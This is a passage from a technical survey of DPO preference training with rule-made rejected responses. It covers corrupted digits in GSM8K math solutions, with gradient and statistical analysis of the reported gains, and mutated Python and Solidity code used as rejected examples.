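This result assumes that the model can give any answer any probability, and that each answer sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Real training violates both assumptions. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that constraints such as stopping early break the exact link between reward and model that DPO relies on. They also note that many datasets have just one pair and one label per prompt, so $a$ always beats $b$ and no finite margin minimizes the loss. Rule-made pairs are nearly always like this, since the original answer always beats its corrupted copy. The loss can keep falling for as long as training lasts, and the final model depends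 on which changes were easiest to make.

### When the rejected response is an edit

A corrupted answer also breaks the independence assumption, because the rule makes it from the chosen response. This is mostly good news.

Moya and colleagues analyse a simplified DPO model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Core features bear on quality, and spurious ones don't. The margin is then

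$$m=\beta\,\bigl(\theta_c\cdot\Delta\phi_c+\theta_s\cdot\Delta\phi_s\bigr)$$

where $\Delta\phi_c$ and $\Delta\phi_s$ are the core and spurious features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and $\theta_c$ and $\theta_s$ are the changes in their weights since training began. A feature with the same value in both answers contributes nothing. A correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit have the same topic, tone, layout and length, so the pair cannot teach a preference for any of them.

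Pairs written by two different models don't have this protection. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that spurious features are more likely to emerge when all the data comes from a few pairs of models than from a large and varied pool. A dataset made with one corruption rule is even more uniform, but far fewer features differ within each pair.

The features that differ are the error itself and anything else the edit changed. Suppose that every edit produces one false line and one leading zero. The margin then depends on the sum of the two features' contributions, and the loss is the same however that sum is split between them. If both features start with zero weight and have the same numerical size, gradient descent moves both weights equally, and half of the margin comes from the leading zero. If the network represents the leading zero twice as strongly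 as the false line, the zero's weight moves twice as fast and each unit of it adds twice as much to the margin, so the leading zero accounts for 80% of the margin.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), summarising Moya's earlier analysis, notes that the model picks up an average difference between chosen and rejected responses from the first gradient step. A spurious feature with no such average difference can also gain weight if it tends to vary together with a core feature.

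Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, with either answer equally likely to be labelled the winner. For leading zeros, a developer could pair a correct solution with a copy in which "7" has become "07" and label the winner at random. The loss on such pairs is lowest when the model gives both answers the same reward. Ties are easy to make by rule, and Moya and colleagues found that a selected subset reduces reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger random set. However, a developer can only write ties for an artifact that somebody has noticed.

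### One digit

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Up to the edit, the correct answer and its edited copy contain the same tokens in the same context, so the gradient terms for those tokens cancel exactly. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAB-PO* that DPO therefore does not directly raise the probability of these shared tokens, even when the model is unsure of them.

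The correct and corrupted answers first differ at the edited token. For example, a small model has written "47 × 86 = 40" and must choose the next digit. The product is 4042, and the model gives the correct digit, 4, a probability of 0.60. It gives 0.39 to 3, its natural mistake, caused by a carry error, and 0.01 to 9. We ignore the later tokens for now.

Say that the corruption rule happens to pick 9. The model can lower the loss by cutting the probability of 9 a hundredfold, to 0.0001, and scaling up the other two digits in proportion. With $\beta$ at 0.2,

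$$m=0.2\left(\log\frac{0.606}{0.60}+\log\frac{0.01}{0.0001}\right)\approx 0.92$$

and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.33. That looks like excellent progress. Yet the correct digit has only gone from 0.60 to 0.606, and the model still makes its usual mistake 39% of the time.

If the rejected response contains 3 instead, the same hundredfold cut frees a lot of probability. The correct digit's probability rises to 0.98, but the loss falls only slightly, to 0.31.

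This calculation shows what the loss allows, but gradient descent may do something different. A language model gives each possible next token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If training could adjust the scores at this position freely, each step would raise the correct digit's score by exactly as much as it lowered the rejected digit's score. The correct digit would then also become more likely relative to the natural mistake, even if the natural mistake never appeared in the data. The last two rows of the table show the result when the loss reaches 0.33.

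| Rejected digit | Change | Correct digit (4) | Natural mistake (3) | Random digit (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before training | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 9 | Rejected digit cut hundredfold | 0.606 | 0.394 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | Rejected digit cut hundredfold | 0.980 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 9 | Equal and opposite changes in score | 0.939 | 0.061 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | Equal and opposite changes in score | 0.992 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

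The advantage of rejecting the natural mistake shrinks from 37 percentage points to 5. Random digits look much more useful on this calculation, but the model would still write 4032 about ten times as often after training that rejects them as after training that rejects its own mistake.

In a real network, the scores can't change independently because every position in every answer shares the same weights, so neither version is a forecast. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the probability of the chosen response fell during DPO, which could not happen in the last two rows.

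Because the network's weights are shared, training on one changed digit can also affect much more than that digit. The easiest way for the network to favour 4042 over 4092 might be to handle carries better, which would also make 4032 less likely and help with 58 × 73. Or it might be to give 9 a lower score in the results of multiplications, which would help with neither. The loss does not distinguish between these changes, so only experiments can show which happens.

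Still, the example gives a developer a reason to aim at likely mistakes. A rule that shifts a digit by one would turn this 4 into a 3 half the time, while a rule that picks any wrong digit at random would do so one time in nine. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) go further and pair a model's own failed solution with a close correction, arguing that the gradient then concentrates on that error. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure of pair quality that also supports this approach. It scores pairs higher when they have many desired differences and little overall distance, measured in both changed tokens and log-probability under the reference model. Both wrong products are one token away from 4042, but in log-probability 4032 is only 0.43 away and 4092 is 4.1 away.

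### After the error

Suppose the corruption rule changes "47 × 86 = 4042" to "47 × 86 = 4092" but leaves the next line, "4042 − 42 = 4000", unchanged. The rejected response then returns to the right number after a mistake. DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, including this recovery.

The chosen response contains the same line, but its upward push doesn't cancel the downward one because the contexts differ. As Dutulescu and colleagues explain, the size of the push on the scores at a token with probability $p$ is $2(1-p)$. After the correct product, the model might give the second 4 in "4042" a probability of 0.99, since it only has to copy the number. The upward push there is 0.02. After "4092", a 9 is more likely in that place and the model might give the 4 only 0.05, which makes the downward push 1.9. The penalty is therefore heaviest at the token where the solution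 returns to the correct number.

A model trained this way learns to keep using its last result, whether right or wrong. This may be harmless or even desirable in most solutions, since steps should follow from each other and models seldom return silently to a correct number they never wrote. It is less desirable when a model should notice its own mistakes. The pairs contain no explicit corrections, such as "that should be 4042", so it is unclear how much of the penalty carries over to them.

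Recomputing the later steps avoids this problem but creates a milder one. The rejected response would continue with "4092 − 42 = 4050", which is correct arithmetic, and DPO would lower its probability too. The model probably gives those tokens a high probability in this context, though, so the effect starts out small.

Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, had a stronger model correct failed solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model, using edits of various sizes. The edited tokens accounted for 94 to 95% of the difference in log-probability between each failed solution and its correction, and the unchanged tokens after the edit accounted for the remaining 5 to 6%. This suggests that the unchanged text has a small effect, but its share could easily be much larger when a rule changes one digit and the next line contradicts it. Even the smallest edits in the study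 changed 276 tokens on average, counting additions and deletions, and the edits weren't designed to leave contradictions behind.

A developer who uses a rule can also leave everything after the error out of the loss. Deshmukh and colleagues tried a version of DPO that counts only the edited tokens. On hard grade-school word problems, this version reached 44% accuracy, and ordinary DPO reached 47% on the same pairs. When they also trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions, the edited-token version reached 60% and ordinary DPO 55%. Counting only the edited tokens therefore doesn't improve accuracy by itself, at least when the pairs are corrections of a model's own mistakes.

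Dutulescu and colleagues reduce the penalty most on rejected tokens whose gradients point the same way as the gradients of chosen responses. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks by 0.97 points over ordinary DPO. The method multiplies each rejected token's penalty by a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so it also weakens the penalty on wrong tokens. The pairs were ordinary answers from language models, where correct passages in a rejected response are less of a problem than they are in a copy of the correct answer with one wrong digit.

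### Does the quality of the rejected response matter?

Pan and colleagues argue that DPO depends mostly on the quality of the chosen responses and little on the quality of the rejected ones. If they are right, the choice between 4032 and 4092 hardly matters.

Their first argument starts from the ratio $p_+/p_-$. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in answers that the chosen source almost never produces, the ratio is close to zero for those answers under either set, and the trained models should be similar. This argument doesn't cover our two wrong products, even though no chosen response contains either of them. A rule that always writes 4092 never produces 4032, so the ratio for 4032 is zero divided by zero. The pairs give no information about it, and the best model can go on making that mistake as often as before. Pan and colleagues themselves prove, for the same kind of idealised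 model, that DPO doesn't raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data, and the same reasoning applies to a missing bad answer.

Their second argument concerns a setting in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. When $\beta$ is small, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ stays near one half for every pair, so the average push from the rejected responses is proportional to

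$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Lowering the probability of a model's own samples in proportion to how often it writes them has no net effect, to a first approximation. Training therefore mainly raises the probability of the chosen responses, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning plus a term that keeps the model near the reference model. Pan and colleagues confirmed this in experiments, where the two kinds of training gave nearly the same scores.

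Corrupted answers don't meet the conditions of this argument. They aren't samples from the model, so there is no reason to expect their pushes to average out. Each one also depends on its chosen response, so the text they share before the edit cancels, which removes most of the imitation. If a chosen solution is well explained, its corrupted copy is too, and the model learns little from the explanation under DPO. The quality of the chosen responses should therefore matter less for edited pairs than it did for Pan and colleagues. This would also explain why Deshmukh and colleagues gained so much by adding imitation of correct solutions.

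Their main experiments used answers that a reward model had sorted by quality. On one set of prompts, improving the chosen responses raised a conversation score from 25.8 to 36.5, while changing the rejected ones kept it between 33.6 and 36.5. Scores on grade-school mathematics changed by less than 2 points in both cases. None of the rejected responses were edited copies, so the results can't show whether the kind of edit matters.

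Cho, Oh and colleagues (*Rethinking DPO*, 2025) argue almost the opposite, that rejected responses dominate DPO. The loss approaches its minimum as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, even if the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the chosen response's probability stays above zero. They also find that the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability is proportional to $1/\pi_\theta(y)$, so it is much steeper for improbable responses. In the digit example, the loss is 60 times as sensitive to the probability of the random digit (0.01) as to that of the correct one (0.60).

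That figure exaggerates the imbalance, because training changes probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting weights. A given change in an improbable token's score barely changes its probability, which cancels the steep slope. So the pushes on the two scores are equal, as the last two rows of the table assume. The point about the minimum still holds, and Cho and colleagues report the same pattern in a real language model.

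Pan and colleagues ask whether worse or better rejected responses produce a better model, and Cho and colleagues ask what makes the loss go down. The overall quality of a corrupted answer may well matter little, as Pan and colleagues expect, while the location and type of the error matter a great deal, because the error is nearly the only difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

To stop the model from lowering the loss through the rejected response alone, Cho and colleagues replace $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ in the loss with a mixture of the trained model's probability and the reference model's, which can't fall to zero. With an even mixture, cutting the random digit's probability a hundredfold would lower the loss only from 0.69 to 0.63, and any large further drop would require raising the correct digit's probability. Under ordinary DPO, the same cut lowers the loss to 0.33, about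 where it would be if the model had learned to carry, so a developer watching the loss could not tell which had happened.

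## Training experiments with altered numbers in mathematical solutions

Only an experiment can show whether training a model against wrong digits improves its mathematics. In 2024, Lahlou and colleagues ran what is still the most direct test of altered numbers as rejected responses. Their model's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose by 3.5 percentage points over SFT. The gain is probably real, but it is smaller than the headline figures suggest, and it's unclear how much of it comes from the wrong digits.

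### The experiment

The training data came from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems with worked solutions. Each of its 7,473 training solutions was split into steps, which gave 34,197 examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each prompt is the question plus the correct steps so far, and the chosen response is the next step alone. The rejected response is that same step with digits replaced at random, and the replacement was repeated if it reproduced the original step. Steps without digits were left out of the preference data.

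One of their examples is about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May:

| Step | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Clips sold in May | 48/2 = 24 | 32/4 = 19 |
| Total | 48+24 = 72 | 25+98 = 12 |
| Final answer | 72 | 13 |

They trained Falcon2-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, with three passes of SFT, then one pass of DPO. They tested it on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, AQuA (254 multiple-choice algebra questions), ARC-Challenge (1,172 science questions) and LastLetterConcat, which asks for the last letters of several words joined together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

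| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC | LastLetterConcat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 | 16.67 |
| After SFT | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 | 17.34 |
| After SFT and DPO | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 | 18.67 |

On ARC, the DPO model answered one fewer question correctly than the original model. The paper lists 500 questions for LastLetterConcat, but no whole number of correct answers out of 500 gives the reported score of 16.67%. The scores would fit a test of 150 questions, in which case the gain over the original model would be three correct answers.

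### How much of the gain is luck?

The abstract reports relative gains of up to 8.47% on GSM8K and 18.73% on AQuA, or 4.63 and 5.90 percentage points. Each figure compares the best run on that test with the original model. But DPO started from the SFT model, so the SFT model is the right baseline for judging what the corrupted digits added. Against that baseline, the GSM8K gain in the table above falls from 4.25 points to 3.48.

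On AQuA, the DPO model answered nine more questions correctly than the model before SFT and eleven more than the model after SFT, because SFT had lost two. That loss seems to come from training too long. With one pass of SFT instead of three, the model scored 33.46%, only four questions below the DPO model. Much of DPO's apparent gain over SFT on this test may therefore be recovery from overtraining.

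We can estimate how much such gains depend on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error of that accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 1.4 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on AQuA. Now suppose two models answer the same questions, and the first solves $b$ that the second misses but misses $c$ that the second solves. The first model's gain is $b-c$ questions, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}$.

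Lahlou and colleagues don't report $b$ and $c$. If the two models' answers were unrelated, they would disagree on nearly half of the questions, which is close to the worst case. Models with a common origin should agree more often, so the last column is based on an assumed disagreement of 20%. All figures are numbers of questions.

| Comparison | Gain | Standard error, unrelated answers | Standard error, 20% disagreement |
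|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DPO over original | 56 | 25 | 16 |
| GSM8K, DPO over SFT | 46 | 25 | 16 |
| AQuA, DPO over original | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| AQuA, DPO over SFT | 11 | 11 | 7 |

A gain of less than two standard errors is hard to distinguish from chance. The GSM8K gain over SFT is between 1.8 and 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably but not certainly real. The AQuA gains could easily be due to chance.

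These estimates don't account for variation between training runs. The paper's appendix gives 58.30% for what appears to be the same DPO setup, which is eight fewer correct answers than the main figure. Lahlou and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of passes and $\beta$ for DPO by accuracy on the GSM8K test set itself. This probably inflates DPO's result slightly, although they ran that search with a different kind of rejected response.

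The best evidence that the gain is real is that it recurred in two more runs. One repeated the procedure with AQuA's training solutions in place of GSM8K's. SFT then scored 54.89% on GSM8K and 31.50% on AQuA, while DPO with corrupted digits scored 57.70% and 37.40%. DPO answered 37 more GSM8K questions correctly than SFT, even though the model had not been trained on any GSM8K problems. The other run used three corrupted versions of each GSM8K step instead of one and reached 59.29%, or 51 more correct answers than SFT. The runs share test questions, so they aren't independent, but luck in training would have had to produce a gain all three times.

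They also tried Mistral-7B, a smaller model from a different developer. It scored above its original 38.51% on GSM8K with every source of rejected responses they tested. This is weaker support, because the gain over the original model includes any effect of SFT.

In an appendix experiment, Lahlou and colleagues put three worked examples at the start of every training prompt. SFT improved slightly, to 55.95%, but DPO fell to 50.11%, answering 60 fewer questions correctly than the original model. This drop is larger than any gain in the study and should worry anyone who wants to copy the method. The test prompts contained five worked examples, so adding them to the training prompts should have made training more like the test. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

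### Other rejected responses and other losses

Lahlou and colleagues also had weaker models write the next step, corrupted the digits in those steps, and used them as rejected responses. The steps came from Gemma-2B, Llama-7B and the Falcon2 model they had already trained with DPO.

| Source of the text before digit corruption | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
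| Correct step, three versions | 59.29 | 33.07 | 76.79 |
| Gemma-2B | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| Gemma-2B, three versions | 51.40 | 35.04 | 76.45 |
| Llama-7B | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| DPO-trained Falcon2 | 55.65 | 33.46 | 76.28 |
| Correct step and Llama-7B, one each | 56.55 | 32.68 | 77.47 |

On GSM8K, corrupting the correct step worked best. Adding Llama-7B's steps to the corrupted ones doubled the number of pairs, but the model answered 31 fewer questions correctly. This fits the argument that when the rejected step is a near-copy of the correct one, the model can learn little except the error. A step from Llama-7B also differs in wording, and learning to prefer one wording over another doesn't help with arithmetic. The Llama-7B runs did better on ARC, but by less than two points, and the standard error for one model there is 1.2.

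The experiment provides little evidence about whether natural errors make better rejected responses. The weak models' steps also contained random digits, which had replaced their natural numerical errors before training.

Lahlou and colleagues then kept the corrupted correct steps but replaced DPO with three other losses. IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, KTO evaluates each answer separately rather than in pairs, and ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage without a reference model. IPO scored 56.40%, ORPO 55.42% and KTO 54.59%, against 55.43% for SFT alone. Compared with SFT alone, training on the corrupted steps raised the number of correct answers by 46 with DPO and 13 with IPO, but did not raise it with ORPO or KTO.

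They tuned each method separately, but may not have found a good setting for ORPO. Its best learning rate was $10^{-8}$, the lowest they tried, and at that rate the model probably hardly changed. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that a rule that works with DPO will work with related methods.

### What random digits can teach

The leading zeros that the rule produces can't explain the accuracy gain. They appear in 27% of the corrupted copies of a step like "48+24 = 72", but models almost never write something like "07 clips", so learning to avoid leading zeros wouldn't help a model on a test.

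Random replacement also produces numbers that contradict the prompt, which is a much bigger complication. In "48/2 = 24", the 48 comes from the question, and replacement leaves it unchanged only once in a hundred times. It leaves the whole left side unchanged once in a thousand. In nearly every pair, the model can therefore distinguish the correct step from the corrupted one before the result, just by comparing the numbers with the prompt.

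The final line needs no arithmetic, because the model only has to copy the result of the previous step, for example 72. Every GSM8K solution ends with such a line, so these lines account for at least 22% of the pairs.

Solving word problems requires copying numbers correctly, so this lesson has some value. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the first error in Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to harder problems. It labelled 34% as calculation errors and 28% as wrong substitutions, meaning a wrong value or symbol in an otherwise sensible step. But a model that substitutes wrongly probably uses another number from the problem, which the rule doesn't do.

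The model also gets some practice at arithmetic. The contexts differ once the first digit has changed, so DPO raises the probability of 24 after "48/2 =" and lowers that of 19 after "32/4 =". Raising the probability of the correct result is much like SFT, which the model had already had for three passes, so some of the gain may come from more imitation of correct results.

Two further runs could have separated these explanations, but Lahlou and colleagues did neither. One would draw the first digit of each number from 1 to 9, which would remove the leading zeros. The other would keep the left side of each equation unchanged, so that the model could learn only from the result.

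The Llama-7B run is the closest thing to a control. Its rejected steps also had leading zeros and numbers that contradict the prompt, yet the model solved only nine more GSM8K questions than after SFT. This suggests that such artifacts don't raise accuracy by themselves, but the evidence is weak because the different wording gave the model an easy way to widen the margin without using the digits.

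### Later work

Falcon2-11B solved barely half of the GSM8K questions before training, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller and later model, already solved 92% before Xu and colleagues trained it. A current model makes few of the slips that training with random digits might correct, so the experiment needs repeating on harder problems and with better rules, which almost nobody seems to have done.

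Better rules exist, but researchers have used them for purposes other than DPO. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes six for GSM8K solutions. They make a calculation wrong, introduce an unsupported number, use the wrong operator, put a valid number in the wrong place, add an unnecessary step, or leave out a necessary one. The rules then recompute the later steps so that the final answer is wrong too. These solutions were used for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. To test error detection, *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses a simpler rule that shifts whole numbers by one, doubles them, or halves them until half of the statements are false. Chi and Wang trained reward models on their logical errors. Any of these rules could supply rejected responses for DPO. The one that puts valid numbers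 in the wrong place looks especially promising because models plausibly make that mistake.

#### Errors edited in by the model

The closest successor is the work by Xu and colleagues, who had the model itself edit errors into its correct steps. Their edits aren't rule-made, but they are small and mostly numerical, and the study has the SFT comparison that digit corruption needs. These are the results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems:

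| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| SFT on the same correct solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 |
| Preference training, sampled errors only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| Preference training, edited errors only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| Preference training, both | 88.4 | 59.9 |

SFT alone provided 6.9 of the 7.7 points gained on MATH, so most of the improvement didn't require wrong answers. Edited errors worked about as well as sampled ones. Preference training was clearly better outside mathematics. SFT lowered the model's score on a coding test from 43.9% to 31.1%, while training on both kinds of pairs raised it to 47.5%.

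The type of error hardly mattered. Models trained on errors from a prompt that asked for any error scored 59.7% on MATH, compared with 59.9% for carefully designed prompts. Models trained on datasets dominated by a single error type scored between 58.6% and 59.0%, but this drop is not much larger than chance could explain on 5,000 questions.

Xu and colleagues also counted the remaining errors by type, using GPT-4o's labels, which agreed with their own in 46 of 50 cases. Adding edited pairs reduced wrong substitutions and omitted terms, two of the types they had edited in, while training on sampled errors alone did not. This is the best sign in mathematics that artificial errors can teach a model to avoid the same types of error. However, the benefit is smaller for better models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the edited pairs added about six correct answers on GSM8K and three on MATH, compared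 with sampled pairs alone.

#### Solutions cut short

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a rule that shortens correct mathematical solutions instead of changing their numbers. They removed the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, and used the remainder as rejected responses. They added 31,500 pairs made this way to 63,000 pairs with sampled errors. GSM8K accuracy after DPO rose from 72.55% to 77.71% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 85.22% to 88.63% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

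These gains look larger than those from random digits, but another table in the paper gives 77.33% and 87.87% for DPO without the extra pairs, which would make the gains only 0.38 and 0.76 points. The paper doesn't explain why the tables differ. The experiments also didn't include a run with 31,500 extra pairs of another kind, so even the larger gains might come from having more data.

Truncation also works differently from changing a number. The rejected response $y_l$ is the beginning of the chosen one, so everything they share cancels. If $t$ is the missing ending and the rule doesn't add an end marker, the margin becomes

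$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t\mid x,y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t\mid x,y_l)}$$

The only way to lower the loss is to make the correct ending more likely, which amounts to imitating the last few lines of good solutions. If an end marker followed the cut, DPO would also discourage the model from stopping early. Either effect could raise the score of a model that sometimes fails to state its answer, even if it gets no better at mathematics.

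#### Step order and sampled errors

Preference experiments on the order of steps in mathematical solutions are just as scarce, and the nearest evidence comes from SFT. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that deleting or shuffling steps in the solutions a model imitates lowers its accuracy far more than changing the content within steps. When enough steps are deleted, training no longer helps. If models learn mainly from how the steps fit together, corrupting digits leaves out most of what they could learn, because the chosen and rejected responses have the same structure.

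Most researchers who apply DPO to mathematics now collect errors from a model. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each problem and weighted every step by its estimated quality. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) kept some control over where the error falls, as a rule would allow. They took a correct solution, chose a step, and had the model continue from there with gradually increasing randomness until it reached a wrong answer. When they raised the randomness all at once, the model sometimes wrote gibberish, which they considered useless for training.

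Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, used sampled errors because synthetic ones may not capture realistic failures. DPO raised their model's GSM8K accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6%, almost the same gain in points as Lahlou and colleagues got from random digits. But they tested on only 350 questions, so the gain amounts to 12 more correct answers, and they didn't train a second model on synthetic errors to test their reason for avoiding them.

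## Training experiments with bugs injected into code

A developer who injects a bug into code can run the program to check whether the bug breaks it. That should make code the easiest place to try rejected responses generated by rules. But few researchers have tried this, and the most detailed comparison of mutation rules for DPO did not include running the programs.

### From a passing program to a rejected one

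This Python function returns the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

To damage a program, a mutation tool first parses its text into a syntax tree. In the tree, `n > best` is a comparison node with three parts: the name `n`, the sign `>` and the name `best`. A mutation operator for comparisons finds this node, replaces the sign and turns the tree back into text. The developer then runs the tests on the resulting mutant and discards it if it passes them all.

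Changing `>` to `<` in a function that finds the largest number in a list makes it return the smallest. Given the list 3, 9, 4, the changed function returns 3 instead of 9, so it fails the test and can serve as a rejected response.

Changing `>` to `>=` makes the function sometimes replace `best` with an equal number, but the function still returns the same result for every list of whole numbers. The change is an equivalent mutant, so no test can catch it.

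A third edit changes `numbers[0]` to `numbers[1]`. The loop still visits every number, so the result is still right unless the list has only one number, in which case the function crashes.

| Edit | Result for 3, 9, 4 | Result for 7 alone | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | Correct |
| `>` to `<` | 3 | 7 | Bug |
| `>` to `>=` | 9 | 7 | Equivalent |
| `numbers[0]` to `numbers[1]` | 9 | Crash | Bug |

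If the only test is the list 3, 9, 4, the third edit passes, just as the equivalent one does. A developer who discards passing mutants loses a usable bug. Treating passing variants as correct does more damage, because a buggy program can then become a chosen response. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used MBPP, a set of 974 short Python exercises with three tests each. Some faulty lines passed every test, so the researchers had a language model write more tests.

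Tests can also be too strict. If an exercise allows results in any order but the test expects a specific one, an edit that only changes the order fails the test, and a correct program becomes a rejected response.

Without tests, the `>=` mutant would go into the data as a rejected response, and DPO would teach the model to prefer `>` for no reason. One such pair hardly matters, but a rule that always changes the operator in the same direction could produce thousands.

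### Three kinds of edit to smart contracts

*RAPO-Sol* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared mutation rules for DPO in Solidity, the main language for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Three models of about 7 billion parameters learned to write a whole contract from a short description. After supervised training, each had one pass of DPO, with the original contract as the chosen response and an edited copy as the rejected one.

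Surface edits rename variables or add comments and unused statements, so most of them leave the contract's behavior alone. General mutations flip comparisons, replace arithmetic operators or swap neighbouring statements. Solidity mutations target the places where contracts tend to have security flaws. For example, one deletes this line, after which anybody can withdraw the money:

```solidity
require(msg.sender == owner, "not owner");
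```

By default, the Solidity rule edits a tenth of the places it could, and always at least one. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure on a scale of 0 to 100 how much a generated contract overlaps with the reference contract in short word sequences.

| Rejected responses | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 31.8 | 28.2 | 38.7 |
| Surface edits | 31.9 | 29.2 | 37.7 |
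| General mutations | 32.2 | 28.5 | 39.0 |
| Solidity mutations, 10% of places | 36.4 | 31.6 | 41.3 |
| Solidity mutations, 30% | 36.0 | 31.1 | 40.7 |
| Solidity mutations, 50% | 33.2 | 29.3 | 39.1 |
| Solidity mutations, 70% | 31.1 | 27.9 | 37.6 |

Ordinary mutations had about as little effect as meaningless edits, while mutations chosen for the programming language raised every model's score. At first sight, this is strong evidence that the choice of rule matters.

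But BLEU is a poor measure of whether a model has learned to avoid bugs. The average contract has 1,738 tokens, so correcting one reversed comparison barely changes the score. General mutations could therefore have taught the models something valuable without noticeably raising BLEU. Solidity mutations often delete whole checks, and a model that learns to write more checks from these pairs will share more text with the reference contracts, even if some of the checks are wrong.

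The second measure has a similar problem. It compares the model's internal representations of the two contracts and gives extra weight to informative Solidity tokens, such as the keywords that control who may call a function. The Solidity mutations change these tokens, among others. Qwen2.5-Coder's score rose from 0.672 to 0.707 with Solidity mutations and fell to 0.663 with general ones.

Wang and colleagues couldn't run the contracts because many depend on files outside the dataset. Their filter checks only that an edited contract has changed, still has its main parts and has balanced brackets, so it lets through equivalent mutants, which are edited contracts that still give the same results. For instance, one of the Solidity edits changes `calldata` to `memory`, which usually makes a function use more gas but doesn't change its result.

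The last rows of the table are more convincing because they use one rule and vary only the amount of editing. More edits meant lower scores for all three models, and at 70% every model scored lower than it had before preference training. DPO soon stops learning from pairs that are easy to separate, so heavily damaged contracts might teach the models little, but that wouldn't explain why training made them worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that heavy edits make the rejected code noisy and unrealistic.

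The loss could also take into account how serious each edit is. *ELMER* (2026) describes a model that learns to propose changes to programs. Its training data is made by damaging programs step by step and then reversing the steps, so that each one becomes an improvement. The loss is a variant of DPO that sets the margin for each pair according to how much the programs' behavior has changed.

### Edits by a model, labels by tests

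For the final version of their paper, Ye and colleagues trained a model with DPO on mutated Python code and measured the result by running programs. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mutations, so only the labelling was rule-based.

They started from APPS+, a collection of 7,413 programming problems with correct solutions, and divided each solution into single lines or blocks of several lines. For each segment, DeepSeek-R1 wrote mutations, which should change what the code does, and refactorings, which should preserve it. They then ran the program with each new segment in place. If the program passed all the tests, they labeled the new version as chosen. Otherwise, they labeled it as rejected.

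Two details of this design reduce problems that mutation usually causes. The training examples stop at the end of the edited segment, so DPO doesn't penalise correct code that follows a bug. Successful refactorings count as chosen responses, so DeepSeek-R1's style appears in both chosen and rejected responses. Style still partly predicts which response is chosen, because the original solutions are always chosen.

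The model trained was DeepSeek-Coder, which has 6.7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved on the first attempt. PPO is a reinforcement learning method, and its reward model here was trained on the line-by-line data.

| Training | APPS+ | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 77.4 | 64.0 | 20.3 |
| SFT | 30.0 | 71.9 | 60.3 | 17.8 |
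| PPO, lines | 35.2 | 77.8 | 67.6 | 22.6 |
| DPO, lines | 36.7 | | | |
| DPO, blocks | 38.8 | 79.5 | 69.4 | 24.2 |

DPO scored 8.8 points higher than SFT on APPS+. The test set held about a quarter of the problems, so this is roughly 160 more solved problems, far too many to explain by luck in which problems were chosen. DPO also improved the untrained model's scores on the three other benchmarks, while SFT lowered them.

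Ye and colleagues conclude that DPO beats PPO for this kind of training. The evidence for this is weaker because the best DPO run used blocks, while PPO used lines. When both use lines, the gap is 1.5 points, or about 28 problems. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the problems, the standard error of the gap would be about 19 problems.

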